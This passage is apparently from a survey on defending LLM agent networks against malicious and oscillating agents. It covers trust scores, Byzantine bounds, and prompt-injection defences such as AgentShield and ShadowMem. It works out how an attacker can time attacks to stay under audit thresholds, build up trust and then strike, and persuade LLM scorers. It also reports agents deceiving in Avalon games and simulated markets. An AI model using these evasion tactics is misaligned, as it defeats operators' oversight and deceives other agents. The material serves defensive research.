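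The tasks probably suited SecMAS, which rewards agreement and so works best when honest agents nearly always agree. Without an attack, the judge found no wrong final answers from SecMAS in any of the five fields. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the tasks and reference answers, Claude Opus 5 checked them, and tasks that failed the check were discarded. GPT-5.6-Sol also ran some of the agents, helped generate the attacks and judged the final answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger adaptive attack might succeed where honest responses vary in quality.

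### The Byzantine assumption

The limit of f malicious agents comes from the Byzantine assumption in distributed computing. This assumption allows malicious participants to behave arbitrarily, including by coordinating and sending different messages to different neighbours, so it usually doesn't need to specify what they know. A guarantee that holds for every possible behaviour also holds for whatever behaviour a fully informed attacker would choose.

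Lee and colleagues adapt this assumption to agent networks. They call an agent Byzantine if it sends unreliable information in at least one round, and they limit each reliable agent to at most F Byzantine neighbours. This limit is known as the F-local bound. With F = 1, a network of hundreds of agents could contain dozens of malicious ones and still satisfy the bound, as long as no reliable agent has more than one of them as a neighbour.

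Their method lets each agent discard at most F neighbours, and never one whose answer it scores as highly as its own. The graph must also be (F+1)-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own group. Every agent then has at least F + 1 neighbours, so it still hears from someone after discarding F, and the discarding can't split the network into parts that never hear from each other. The five-agent panel passes for F = 1 because every agent is connected to every other. Five agents in a chain or a star would fail because their outermost agents have only one neighbour each.

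This guarantees that every message an agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst message from a reliable agent. But the agent scores the messages itself, using an LLM, so a wrong answer stays if it persuades the LLM, much as persuasive responses got past the honest evaluators behind the geometric median. Lee and colleagues' comparison with CP-WBFT doesn't test this weakness, because the adversary's main advantage there was false confidence, which their method ignores. An attacker who knew the scoring prompt would instead write messages to persuade the scorer.

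The Byzantine assumption covers oscillation without modelling it. An agent that is honest on 99 questions and lies on the next counts as Byzantine throughout, because it deviated in some round. A guarantee that holds for any behaviour in every round therefore holds whichever questions the agent attacks. The timing of an attack also makes no difference to SecMAS, which evaluates each set of responses afresh and keeps no record. An attacker gains nothing by building up trust, but an agent that has lied a hundred times starts the next question with the same standing as every other agent.

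This protection may disappear when a network adds trust scores. Suppose honest mistakes have lowered the scores of agents 1 to 4 to 0.4, while agent 5, the only malicious one, has behaved well and has a score of 0.9. If three honest agents vote for the right answer and the fourth votes for the wrong one, agent 5 can join the wrong side and win by 1.3 to 1.2. A limit on the number of malicious agents therefore no longer limits their influence.

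### When honest agents make mistakes

LLM agents make mistakes routinely, whereas classical distributed systems mostly deal with components that normally work correctly. Lee and colleagues divide Byzantine agents into faulty ones, which follow the protocol but give wrong answers, and adversarial ones, which don't follow it. They note that the other agents can't tell the two apart. For example, an invented fact looks the same whether an attacker planted it or a model produced it by accident.

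This makes any fixed bound hard to interpret. In their seven-agent test, Lee and colleagues set F to 3 although there was only one adversary, because two honest agents on a weaker model counted as faulty for their ordinary errors. A faulty agent may also be wrong on one question and right on the next, so the number of Byzantine agents depends on the question as well as the network.

How often the panel is wrong when one agent is an attacker depends heavily on how accurate the honest agents are. Suppose each honest agent is wrong on 10% of questions, independently of the others, and the majority answer wins. (SecMAS would choose the same side as the majority on a yes-or-no question with five agents and f = 1.) If all five agents are honest, the panel is wrong when at least three of them are, which happens on 0.9% of questions. If agent 5 always votes for the wrong answer, two honest mistakes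 are enough, and the panel is wrong on 5.2%. On harder questions, where each honest agent is wrong 30% of the time, the panel is wrong on 16% without the attacker and 35% with it.

Real agents are unlikely to err independently, especially if they run on the same model. They may agree on a wrong answer, which a rule that rewards agreement will then select even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often as the number of different models in the pool rose from two to eight, which they attribute to greater diversity. Adding different models may be a better use of an operator's money than adding more copies of one model, since enlarging the groups beyond a single agent lowered attack success only slightly.

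The Byzantine assumption is still useful despite this objection. An operator can measure how often honest agents are wrong together on the kinds of questions the network will face, and choose F or f to allow for those errors as well as for an attacker. But a claim such as "tolerates 20% malicious agents" needs to come with the honest error rate, and testing a rule on tasks that honest agents always get right will make it look more robust than it is.

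### Knowledge or repeated tries?

Two studies of single agents help show how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence and how much from revising the attack. They can't answer this for networks, because a single agent has no peers to outvote or persuade.

Rassul and Rashid tested their defence, AgentShield, against attackers who know about it but do not revise their attacks. It is unrelated to the 2025 defence of the same name that Li and colleagues use as a baseline. Rassul and Rashid's system adds fake tools and credentials to an agent's environment, and checks the values the agent sends to real tools against an approved list. If an instruction hidden in an email or document takes over the agent, the agent may set off one of these traps.

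The experiment used 48 attacks across three tiers of knowledge. Attackers in the first tier knew only that some defence existed, the second knew the names of the fake tools, and the third knew all three layers of the defence. With four models, three languages and three repeats, 1,728 runs were planned, and the results table includes 1,722. The results are broken down by model and not by tier, so they can't show how much each extra piece of knowledge helped.

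AgentShield caught all 43 attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded on GPT-5-mini, the other commercial model, so the finding that none evaded detection on the commercial models comes entirely from GPT-4o-mini. On the two open models, 7 of 41 successful attacks evaded detection. Rassul and Rashid trace all seven to two gaps that they consider fixable.

In the main test, which used attacks not written to evade AgentShield, the system missed 12 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Attackers who knew about the defence therefore did worse than those who didn't. Knowing about a defence shouldn't make an attacker less effective, so the most likely explanation is that the 48 attacks were weak. (The counts may be unreliable, since the main test had 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, while attacks on that model had a 0% success rate in another test, even with no defence.)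 Rassul and Rashid also concede that an attack would pass every layer if it used only approved tools, values and recipients. An attacker in the third tier could work this out from the design. None of the 48 fixed attacks evaded AgentShield on commercial models, but a fully informed attacker might do much better.

Outside attackers also struggled to use what they knew. Some told the agent to avoid a particular tool because it was a trap, yet agents called the fake tools 87 times across the four models. These attackers could only try to persuade the agent. An attacker who controlled agent 5 in the panel could program it never to call the fake tools, so AgentShield's results may not carry over to insiders.

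ShadowMem tests nearly the opposite combination. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider attacks that develop over many turns, each of which may look harmless. Their defence keeps a second memory containing only facts relevant to safety, and a judge checks each proposed action against it. In this setting, which they call grey-box, the attacker can watch what the agent does and revise the attack in response, but has no access to the defence or the model's parameters.

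When the attacker was the user, chaining tool calls that looked innocent on their own, ShadowMem reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8.3%, while the agent completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. When the attacker instead planted text in what the agent read, the attack success rate fell to 0%, and the agent completed 73% of harmless tasks, about the same as with no defence. These are strong results against an attacker who revises the attack but doesn't know that there is a second memory, or what it keeps. An attacker who knew this could try to make each step look irrelevant to safety.

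The SecMAS experiments come closest to comparing the two advantages in an agent network. Wang and colleagues tested ReMA alongside three simpler attacks that write malicious responses without using feedback to revise them. Against the geometric-median rule, the simpler attacks succeeded on 5% to 15% of tasks. ReMA succeeded on about 50% with none of the three pieces of knowledge and about 92% with all of them. Revising responses on a copy built from guesses therefore seems to have added roughly 40 percentage points, and knowledge another 40.

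That split is only approximate. ReMA differs from the simpler attacks in other ways, such as drafting several responses at once with a combining rule in mind. The experiment also has no attacker that knows the rule but writes only one response, so it can't isolate the effect of knowledge. The closest test is in *AgentShield*, where the fixed attacks gained no visible benefit from their designers' knowledge. A fourth attack in the SecMAS experiments, ObliInjection, shows that optimisation alone isn't enough. It tunes its text to influence a language model without accounting for the combining rule, and it succeeded on only 10% to 15% of tasks even in the full-knowledge setting.

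On this evidence, repeated attempts mattered at least as much as knowledge, which helped mainly by making the attempts more accurate. A white-box test with a handful of fixed attacks can be easier to pass than a test in which a less informed attacker gets 15 rounds of revision. Researchers who report a white-box result should therefore state how many attempts the attacker had and whether it could practise on a copy of the defence.

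## Testing against attackers that alternate between honest and malicious behaviour

An attacker who knows nothing about a defence and can't revise its messages can still choose when its agent attacks. The SecMAS experiments don't test this, since their malicious agents attack on every task. But timing may matter as much as knowledge of the defence when the defence records agents' past behaviour, because it has to tolerate some bad entries.

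Suppose that each honest agent on the panel answers 10% of questions wrongly, and that the audit labels every wrong answer unsafe. If the operator removed an agent after one unsafe label, an honest agent would have only a 12% chance of lasting 20 questions, and the panel would probably lose at least three of its four honest members. The operator therefore has to tolerate unsafe labels on about 10% of answers. If Agent 5 attacks on 10% of questions and answers the rest correctly, it will have the same record as an honest agent. A more accurate audit wouldn't help, because the labels are already correct. But Agent 5 has to be unusually good at the task, because if it also made honest mistakes at the usual rate, 19% of its answers would be labelled unsafe and it would stand out.

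Agent 5 can also choose which questions to attack, whereas honest agents make mistakes wherever the questions are hard. If one question in ten is about approving a large payment, agent 5 can save all its attacks for those. A defence that forces an attacker to behave on 90% of questions prevents most of the harm when all questions matter about equally, but it may prevent much less when the stakes vary a lot or when one successful attack does lasting damage.

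### Reputation systems and the on-off attack

Researchers studied this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers exchange files or services and rate one another afterwards. In *TrustGuard* (2005), Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu warned that a malicious node (a computer in the network) could behave well until it had a good reputation and then cheat, or keep alternating between building its reputation and "milking" it. They called this strategic oscillation. They wanted a trust score that reacted to sudden changes in behaviour but tolerated unintentional errors. These two aims conflict for the same reason as on the panel.

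To compare attackers, they defined the cost that a malicious node pays:

cost = the long-run average of (behaviour − trust).

Behaviour is the share of transactions that the node carries out honestly at a given time, and trust is its score at that time, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When behaviour is above trust, the node is doing honest work that its score doesn't yet reflect, and when it is below trust, the node is exploiting a reputation it no longer deserves. If the score is a simple average of past conduct, the cost is about zero, because behaviour and trust have the same average over a full cycle. In the simulations, the cost under a simple score was almost zero however long the nodes' cycles were.

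TrustGuard's own score also used the node's history and recent changes in its behaviour. The length of the history mattered a great deal. For nodes that switched every 10 time units, the costs were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02 when the system stored 5, 10 and 15 intervals of history. If the memory is shorter than an honest phase, a node can begin each new attack with no stored record of the last one. Srivatsa and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knew the length of the memory would set its cycle to match. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it varied the length of the memory and not the attacker's cycle. They also gave history slightly more weight in the longest setting than in the shortest.

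Storing more history makes these attacks harder, but it takes more space and computing time. TrustGuard can store older behaviour in less detail, so that eight values cover 256 intervals. A node could still erase its record of bad behaviour by behaving well for 256 intervals, but this would take far more honest work than with a shorter history.

The simulations also compared four patterns of malicious behaviour in a network of about 1,024 nodes: switching at regular intervals, switching at random intervals, holding a random level of honesty for a random time, and varying smoothly in a wave. The attacker's costs were in the ratio 1 : 2.28 : 2.08 : 1.36, so regular switching had the lowest cost. Nodes with random timing often missed the moment when their reputation was highest, while the wave-like ones exploited it too gradually. Regular switching might do worse against a defence that, unlike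 TrustGuard, looks for repeating patterns.

These simulated attackers are simpler than the strategic malicious node that Srivatsa and colleagues define, which adapts its behaviour over time to best serve its goals. In all four patterns, the node acts without checking its score, so the simulations can't show how a node would do if it planned each attack around its current score.

The paper does describe an attacker who exploits delays in enforcement. In TrustGuard, a trusted third party settles disputes, but it is online only part of the time to limit its exposure to attack. A node that knows the schedule can cheat as soon as the third party goes offline, and the node's score won't fall until the third party returns and processes the complaints. An operator who audited the panel's messages once a night would give agent 5 the same opportunity.

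Similar questions soon arose in wireless networks where devices relay each other's messages. In *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2006) identified attacks on trust scores in these networks and simulated defences against them. In sensor networks, an attacker may capture a device that the others already trust. *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* describes captured devices that behave well or badly as opportunities arise, to try to avoid detection. Its defence, O2Trust, counts a device's past misbehaviour against its present score.

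Later simulations differ in how often the attacker attacks. Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, simulated an on-off attack at a rate of 50% on radios that pool their readings to decide whether a frequency is free. Salimitari, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks*, instead define the attack by the ratio of quiet time to attack time. They use ratios such as 2:1 and 3:1, where the attacker attacks a third or a quarter of the time. They reject equal phases as not truly inconsistent, and very high ratios as unrealistic because the attacker would be honest most of the time.

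Excluding very high ratios also excludes a sleeper agent that waits months to make one attack. That exclusion is understandable for a sensor network, where an attacker may need to distort many readings to change the overall result. But in an agent network, a single message could lead another agent to delete a database, so an attacker might accept a ratio of 1,000:1.

Salimitari and colleagues also explain why on-off attacks are hard to distinguish from ordinary faults. In their model, an imperfect monitor labels each reading as compromised, not compromised or undecided, and the attacker tries to make its attacks look like temporary noise. Ordinary trust scores then either react too slowly or recover too quickly once the attacker returns to good behaviour. LLM agents' routine mistakes may make such attacks even harder to detect.

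### Five rules for choosing when to attack

An oscillating attacker can be described as a rule that chooses between honest and malicious behaviour at each step. Let a(t) be 1 if agent 5 attacks on question t and 0 if it answers honestly. The rule may use the question number, the question itself, chance, or what agent 5 has seen so far. Over T questions, the attack fraction is

(a(1) + a(2) + … + a(T)) / T.

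The table applies five such rules to eight questions, with H for an honest answer and M for a malicious one. The attack fraction is 25% in every row.

| Rule | Agent 5 attacks when | Example | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | t is a multiple of 4 | H H H M H H H M | Nothing about the defence |
| Random switching | a random draw with probability 0.25 comes up | H M H H H H M H | Nothing about the defence |
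| One switch after a build-up | t is greater than 6 | H H H H H H M M | Roughly how long a good record takes to build |
| Trigger | the question mentions a chosen company | H H M H H H M H | How to recognise the trigger |
| Score-dependent | its estimated score would stay at 0.5 or above after an unsafe label | M H H M H H H H | Its own record, the audit and the scoring rule |

Only the score-dependent rule requires detailed knowledge of the defence. Any insider could follow the other four, so an operator who considers white-box attackers unrealistic still has reason to test them.

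In a **fixed cycle**, Agent 5 attacks on k of every P questions, so the attack fraction is k/P. In the table, k is 1 and P is 4, which matches Salimitari and colleagues' 3:1 ratio of honest to malicious behaviour. The attacker only has to count questions, but it can choose a better cycle if it knows how much history the operator stores.

With **random switching**, agent 5 attacks 25% of questions only on average. In eight questions, it would make no attacks about 10% of the time and three or more about 32% of the time. A defence could therefore look good or bad by luck in a single test run. Agent 5 could also group its attacks together by drawing a random length for each honest or malicious phase, as in TrustGuard's second pattern.

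An attacker can build up a good reputation through honest behaviour and then switch once to malicious behaviour. This strategy is particularly attractive if the attacker knows when the series of questions will end, since a bad reputation can't hurt the attacker after the last question.

Under a trigger rule, the attacker is malicious only when a question contains the trigger. The attacker in Li and colleagues' threat model follows this rule. The attack fraction depends on how often the trigger appears, so the attacker doesn't control it unless it can also submit questions. If the test questions never contain the trigger, agent 5 is honest throughout, and the test provides no evidence about the defence.

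**Score-dependent switching.** Suppose agent 5 starts with 9 units of good evidence and 1 of bad, which gives it a score of 0.9. The audit labels every malicious answer unsafe and every honest answer safe. Each safe label adds 1 to the good total, and each unsafe label adds 5 to the bad total.

On question 1, an unsafe label would lower agent 5's score to 9/15 = 0.6, so the agent attacks. A second unsafe label would lower the score to 9/20 = 0.45, below the agent's chosen floor, so it answers the next two questions honestly. By question 4, it has 11 units of good evidence and can attack again, because an unsafe label would now bring the score to 11/22 = 0.5. It then has to wait until question 10 before attacking again.

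In the example, agent 5 can predict exactly what the audit will do. If the audit unexpectedly missed some malicious answers, agent 5 would underestimate its score and pass up attacks it could have made. If the audit sometimes flagged honest answers, agent 5 would overestimate its score and might attack when its real score was too low. The attacker can reduce the second risk by choosing a higher floor, but agent 5 would then attack less often.

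Under this scoring rule, all five sequences would leave agent 5 with a score of about 0.58 after eight questions, because running totals do not depend on the order of events. Order still affects how much influence agent 5 has when it attacks. If it answers six questions honestly first, its score is 0.94 at its first attack and 0.71 at its second, compared with 0.90 and 0.65 under the score-dependent rule. The patient agent therefore has slightly more weight in both votes without knowing anything about the score.

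Knowing the score becomes an advantage over a longer series. If the patient agent kept attacking from question 7, its score would fall below 0.3 after its seventh attack, on question 13, and the panel would remove it. The score-dependent agent would attack only three times in the same 13 questions, but it could continue indefinitely. Which agent is more dangerous depends on whether the attacker wants a short burst of damage or a lasting presence. A test that reports only the attack fraction, or only the final score, can't distinguish these cases.

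### Do LLM agents do this without instructions?

An attacker can write any of these rules into a malicious agent's prompt or code, so the threat does not depend on a model inventing the strategy. If models did invent it, an attacker could give an agent a goal and let it choose when to act maliciously. An agent that nobody had hijacked might also alternate this way if its assigned goal conflicted with those of the other agents.

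Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, studied agents playing The Resistance: Avalon, a hidden-role game. In the five-player version, three good players try to complete three of up to five missions, while two evil players secretly try to make the missions fail. The group chooses a small team for each mission, and an evil player on the team can sabotage the mission or let it succeed. Early sabotage casts suspicion on everyone on the team, including the evil player, who may therefore do better by cooperating first and sabotaging later.

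Ellawela reports on 188 games in which all the agents ran on GPT-5.1 and most kept memories from one game to the next. Agents cooperated early before turning to sabotage in 9 of 12 five-player games (75%) with medium or high reasoning effort, and in 27 of 76 (36%) with low effort. Most of those 76 games came from outside the part of the study that deliberately varied reasoning effort. Within that part, the strategy appeared in none of the six low-effort games.

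The difference between 9 of 12 and 0 of 6 would arise by chance just under 1% of the time if the games were independent, but they weren't entirely independent because the agents remembered earlier games. The strategy was slightly more common at medium effort (5 of 6) than at high effort (4 of 6), so the study doesn't show that more reasoning always produces more patience. The evidence is stronger that a model can adopt a build-up strategy, which even low-effort agents did in about a third of games.

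The evil players lacked instructions only about timing. Their prompts included instructions to deceive the others while appearing trustworthy, and to choose between success and failure "strategically". The rules also gave them a strong reason to wait, because sabotage on a two-person team exposes the saboteur to immediate suspicion. An agent working on ordinary tasks might have no comparable reason to delay.

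The study offers some evidence that a good reputation gives LLM agents more influence. In a series of 50 games, the two players whom the others had described most favourably joined 46% more mission teams in the later games than the two described least favourably. This is a correlation, and the players' behaviour could have caused both their reputations and their selection for teams. Memory may also have helped the good side. In matched sets of 60 games, evil teams won 40 with memory and 48 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The games show that models use the strategy, but Ellawela does not report whether evil players who cooperated early won more often.

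*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated market to compare what agents say they would do with what they do. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers could offer high-quality goods, which cost $4 to make and sold for $8, or low-quality goods, which cost $2 and sold for $3. They could also advertise a low-quality product as high-quality, for a profit of $6 instead of the $4 from an honest high-quality sale. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and could then leave a good or bad rating.

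In every round, the researchers interviewed each seller separately about five weaknesses of reputation systems, drawn from earlier work by Kerr and Cohen. When asked to imagine that this was the final round and that its reputation would then disappear, every seller in all five runs said every time that it would switch to low quality to maximise profit. About 63% said they would adopt a new identity if they had many bad reviews, and 43% would exploit buyers at the start, before anyone had ratings. Only 16% planned to cheat during the delay before ratings became visible.

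The 100% figure is weak evidence of a tendency to deceive. The sellers were instructed only to maximise total profit, and the question offered two answers, one of which explicitly maximised profit. They were also told in the question that their reputation no longer mattered. Their agreement shows that GPT-4o could recognise the profitable choice, which an attacker would need it to do, but not that a seller would think of the strategy unprompted or follow it when the last round arrived.

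The sellers' conduct was less extreme than their stated plans. False claims of high quality made up about 26% of listings in one set of runs and 13% in another. After the first round, the number of low-quality goods, including those honestly advertised, settled at 10 to 13 per round. Every round had at least 13 high-quality goods, though the final round should have had almost none if all ten sellers had done what they said they would. Lei and colleagues found more talk of deception in the sellers' reasoning from rounds 8 to 10, but the product counts show no comparable surge.

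The market also gave sellers little reason to build trust. Buyers had so much money that they bought every item on sale, whatever the seller's rating, so a purely profit-seeking seller should have cheated from the first round. The sellers may have held back because their prompt said that a good rating might attract more buyers. False listings fell from 46 per run to between 7 and 10 when the researchers added messages about financial pressure, even though these might have been expected to encourage cheating.

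There is better evidence that people take advantage of others when they are about to leave a market. Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that negative feedback for eBay sellers rose 44% before they left the site. A trust score does little to deter a seller who is about to leave, because its main penalty is the loss of future business.

Lei and colleagues also tested a penalty that doesn't depend on future rounds. Sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. False listings fell from 46 to 14 per run. The deposit was optional, so sellers could still cheat without one, but those who staked it faced the same loss in the last round as in the first.

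## How much misbehaviour a trust score lets through

The $8 deposit in Lei and colleagues' market set a fixed price for each false claim. A trust score also penalises misbehaviour, but the penalty depends on the operator's settings: how heavily an unsafe label counts, where the isolation threshold lies and how long old conduct stays on record. These settings determine how often an oscillating attacker can attack and still keep its place in the network. For one common type of score, simple algebra gives that frequency. The figures for the five-agent panel were calculated for this report from published rules, with assumed settings where the papers give none, and are not test results.

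### The Beta score

In 2002, Jøsang and Ismail proposed the Beta reputation system, which treats an agent's honesty as an unknown probability and estimates it from the agent's record. As *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media* (2021) explains, the system starts with two counts, α and β, both equal to 1, which makes every probability equally plausible. Each good rating adds 1 to α and each bad one adds 1 to β. The panel's score is the mean of the resulting Beta distribution, α / (α + β). A new agent therefore starts at 0.5, and eight good ratings and one bad one would raise its score to 9/11, or 0.82.

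*MiniRep* (2026), a study of debating LLM agents, still uses the method as a baseline and allows partial credit, so a middling answer adds a fraction to each count.

Li and colleagues added the penalty factor Ψ for unsafe labels and the weight ω, which is at least 1 and rises with the task's importance. They say a single high-confidence malicious action "can trigger a rapid trust collapse".

Whether this is true depends on numbers the paper doesn't give, including Ψ. The paper sets every agent's initial score to 1.0, which would require β to start at 0, but it also lists α = 0.95 and β = 0.25 among its settings. If those were the starting counts, the initial score would be 0.79. The calculations for the panel therefore assume that Ψ is 10, both counts start at 1 and ω is always 1. They keep Li and colleagues' isolation threshold of 0.3.

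### The highest attack rate an agent can sustain

Suppose the audit labels a share q of agent 5's answers unsafe. On average, each answer then adds 1 − q to α and Ψq to β. After many answers the starting counts hardly matter, and the score settles at

long-run score = (1 − q) / ((1 − q) + Ψq).

Agent 5 keeps its place if this is at least the isolation threshold t. Solving for q gives the largest share of unsafe labels it can survive:

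largest q = (1 − t) / ((1 − t) + Ψt).

With t = 0.3 and Ψ = 10, this limit is 0.7/3.7, or about 19%. Agent 5 could have almost one in five of its answers labelled unsafe for as long as the panel runs. A threshold of 0.5 would lower the limit to 9%. The limit is the same for a fixed cycle and for random switching, but an agent that switches at random would have to stay somewhat below it, because an unlucky run of attacks could push its score under the threshold.

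This limit applies to labels, and audits make mistakes. If the audit detects a share d of attacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest answers, an agent with attack fraction a receives unsafe labels on

q = da + f(1 − a)

of its answers. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.02, the largest attack fraction is (0.189 − 0.02) / (0.8 − 0.02), or about 22%. An audit that detected fewer than 19% of attacks and raised no false alarms would let agent 5 attack on every question.

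The harm also depends on what happens to a flagged message. Li and colleagues' system can block it. Only the undetected fifth of the attacks, about 4% of agent 5's messages, would then get through. On the panel, the labels affect only the scores, so every attack reaches the other agents.

The formula does not include intent, so the system also removes an honest agent with the same share of unsafe labels. Suppose the audit flags every wrong answer. An honest agent that is wrong on 10% of questions would settle at a score of 0.47. On harder questions, where it is wrong 30% of the time, it would settle at 0.19. The system would eventually remove all four honest agents on those harder questions, while agent 5, if it knew the answers, could stay by lying on only 15% of them.

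The weight ω could help when some questions matter more than others. In the earlier case, one question in ten is about a large payment. If ω were always 1, agent 5 could attack all the payment questions and stay in the network, because 10% is below the limit. If payment questions had a weight of 5 and the audit labelled everything correctly, it could attack only about 53% of them. Each attack on a payment question would add 50 to β, but each honest answer to one would receive five times the usual credit, which would offset part of the penalty.

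### Stored credit

The long-run limit doesn't show how much damage an agent can do in a single burst. After 100 safe answers, agent 5 has α = 101 and β = 1, so its score is 0.99. One unsafe label lowers this to 0.90. If agent 5 then attacks on every question and the audit catches every attack, its score stays above 0.3 until the 24th unsafe label, which lowers it to 101/342, or about 0.295.

At these settings, a single unsafe label removes an agent immediately only if it falls on one of the agent's first four answers. If the audit flags 10% of honest newcomers' answers, about 34% of those newcomers would be gone within four questions. To prevent this, an operator would have to give new agents some initial credit, which malicious newcomers would also receive.

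One unsafe label would remove an agent with 100 safe answers only if ω × Ψ were at least 235 for that answer. An operator could reserve such a severe penalty for the most critical tasks. If it applied to every task, an audit with a 2% false-alarm rate would eventually remove every honest agent. In Li and colleagues' 100-turn case study, the system did not isolate the sleeper agent until turn 69.

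The table shows the effect of changing Ψ while the threshold stays at 0.3.

| Penalty factor Ψ | Largest share of unsafe labels an agent can survive | Unsafe label that removes an agent after 100 safe answers | Long-run score of an honest agent with 10% unsafe labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 235th | 0.90 |
| 5 | 32% | 47th | 0.64 |
| 10 | 19% | 24th | 0.47 |
| 20 | 10% | 12th | 0.31 |
| 50 | 4% | 5th | 0.15 (removed) |
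| 235 | 1% | 1st | 0.04 (removed) |

If honest agents receive unsafe labels on 10% of their answers, the highest usable penalty is 21. At that penalty, agent 5 can still match their error rate and stay in the network. An audit that separated honest mistakes from attacks would allow a higher penalty.

Stored credit can instead take the form of smaller penalties for agents with long records, even when their scores are no higher than a newcomer's. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system shared by several agents, also starts agents at 1.0 and blocks them from writing or deleting when their score falls below 0.3. It adds or subtracts a small amount for each signal rather than computing a ratio of counts, and that amount shrinks as the agent's total number of signals grows. Flagged content has the largest penalty, 0.03 before shrinking. A new agent would lose write access at the 27th flagged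 item, and an agent with a perfect score and 100 earlier signals would lose it at the 53rd.

### Letting old evidence fade

One way to limit stored credit is to shrink both counts slightly before adding each new label. The original Beta system allowed this, and *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) multiplies them by 0.985 at each step. With that factor, α cannot exceed 1 / (1 − 0.985), or about 67, however long agent 5 behaves well. An agent with a long perfect record would lose its place at the 14th unsafe label in a row. Without the shrinking, an agent with 1,000 safe answers would keep its place through 233 unsafe labels in a row.

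Fading doesn't change the 19% limit, because it shrinks both counts in the same proportion. Nipu and colleagues prove that, for a score with the same penalty rule, the long-run value depends on the agent's reliability and the penalty but not on the fading factor. Fading therefore helps against a sleeper agent that builds up trust before one burst of attacks, but not against an agent that attacks at a low, steady rate.

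Fading also lets an agent regain trust sooner after an attack. After 13 unsafe labels in a row, agent 5 would have a score of 0.32 and need about 185 safe answers to return to 0.9. Without fading, an agent with 100 safe answers and 23 unsafe labels would need almost 2,000 more safe answers. An operator choosing a fading factor has to decide whether a large burst of unsafe answers or a quick return to high trust would do more harm.

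Fading can also depend on time instead of the number of answers. Cairn, the system in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), moves both counts back towards 1 as time passes, so an agent needs new ratings from third parties to keep a high score. But a malicious agent could attack and then wait for the bad ratings to fade. If fading depended on the number of answers, the attacker would have to give honest answers in the meantime.

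### Making trust fall faster than it rises

In *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks*, Kang and Wu (2014) looked for a trust score that on-off attacks couldn't exploit. In the networks they studied, computers called peers pass pieces of video to one another, and a malicious peer mixes polluted pieces with clean ones. A peer that pollutes one piece in three can keep its score above 0.5 if the score is the ratio of clean pieces to all pieces, or a Beta score with no penalty.

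Their condition is that a number of polluted pieces must lower trust by more than the same number of clean pieces would raise it. They propose the score

trust = e^(−ρ × polluted pieces) × clean pieces / (clean pieces + η),

where ρ sets the penalty for pollution and η sets how slowly trust builds up. They claim that this score meets the condition whenever ρ > ln(1 + 1/η). The claim is too general. With η = 10 and ρ = 0.1, a peer that has sent one clean piece would gain about nine times as much trust from another clean piece as it would lose from a polluted one. But the condition does hold for the values in their simulations, η = 1 and ρ = ln 2, at which each polluted piece halves the score. A peer that polluted half its pieces fell below 0.1 within 10 interactions. Under the plain ratio, it stayed above 0.5, and a peer that polluted 20% stayed above 0.8.

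Meeting the condition isn't enough to stop an oscillating attacker, because the condition compares equal numbers of good and bad acts and the attacker can behave well most of the time. On the panel, at any score above the threshold, one unsafe label lowers an agent's score by more than one safe label raises it. Even so, Agent 5 can receive unsafe labels on 19% of its answers indefinitely.

Kang and Wu's score is also stricter because clean pieces can't make up for polluted ones. After two polluted pieces, the score can never exceed 0.25 unless the record fades, so an honest agent that was wrong on 10% of questions would typically fall below 0.3 after about 20. Kang and Wu therefore let the record fade, bad evidence more slowly than good. If polluted pieces faded by a factor of 0.985 a step, an agent could survive having roughly 2.6% of its answers labelled unsafe. That limit is still too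 strict for most LLM agents.

Fading good and bad evidence at different rates in the Beta score would have the same effect as raising the penalty. If good evidence faded by 0.985 a step and bad evidence by 0.995, bad evidence would last about three times as long. This would raise the effective penalty from 10 to 30 and lower the limit from 19% to 7%, again below the honest error rate in the example.

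Kang and Wu also use two thresholds to avoid cutting off honest peers with poor connections. In their test, a peer with a score below 0.5 got no requests, one above 0.9 was always eligible, and one in between was used half the time. This gave a higher data rate than a single threshold of 0.8, especially when the network was unreliable. An operator of an agent network could similarly give agents with middling scores only low-stakes work, which would limit the damage an attacker could do without removing every agent that makes mistakes.

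Salimitari and colleagues make recovery depend on the agent's past. Good conduct has a large weight when the running average is above a threshold and a very small weight when it is below. Their score summarises data from a whole network, with 100 devices in the simulations, so isolated errors largely average out. A score for a single LLM agent has no such averaging, so one honest mistake could leave the agent below the threshold, where recovery is slow.

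### Making a low score cost opportunities

These calculations assume that an agent can keep attacking until its score falls below the threshold. *ReDS* (Akavipat, Al-Ameen and colleagues, 2018) studied a system in which a lower score reduces an attacker's opportunities much sooner. In its peer-to-peer networks, nodes find files by passing a query from one to the next, and each node chooses among several candidates to receive it. A node that attacks loses trust, so the others send it fewer queries. It must then either stop attacking while it rebuilds its score or accept that it will rarely be chosen.

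Their analysis has one malicious candidate with score s and one honest candidate with score h. The chance of choosing the malicious one is

s^b / (s^b + h^b),

where b is how strongly the choice favours the higher score. If s is 0.8 and h is 0.9, the malicious candidate gets 47% of the queries when b = 1 and almost none when b = 100. The score is a moving average in which the latest result has a weight of either 0.01, so that the system learns slowly, or 0.5, so that it learns quickly.

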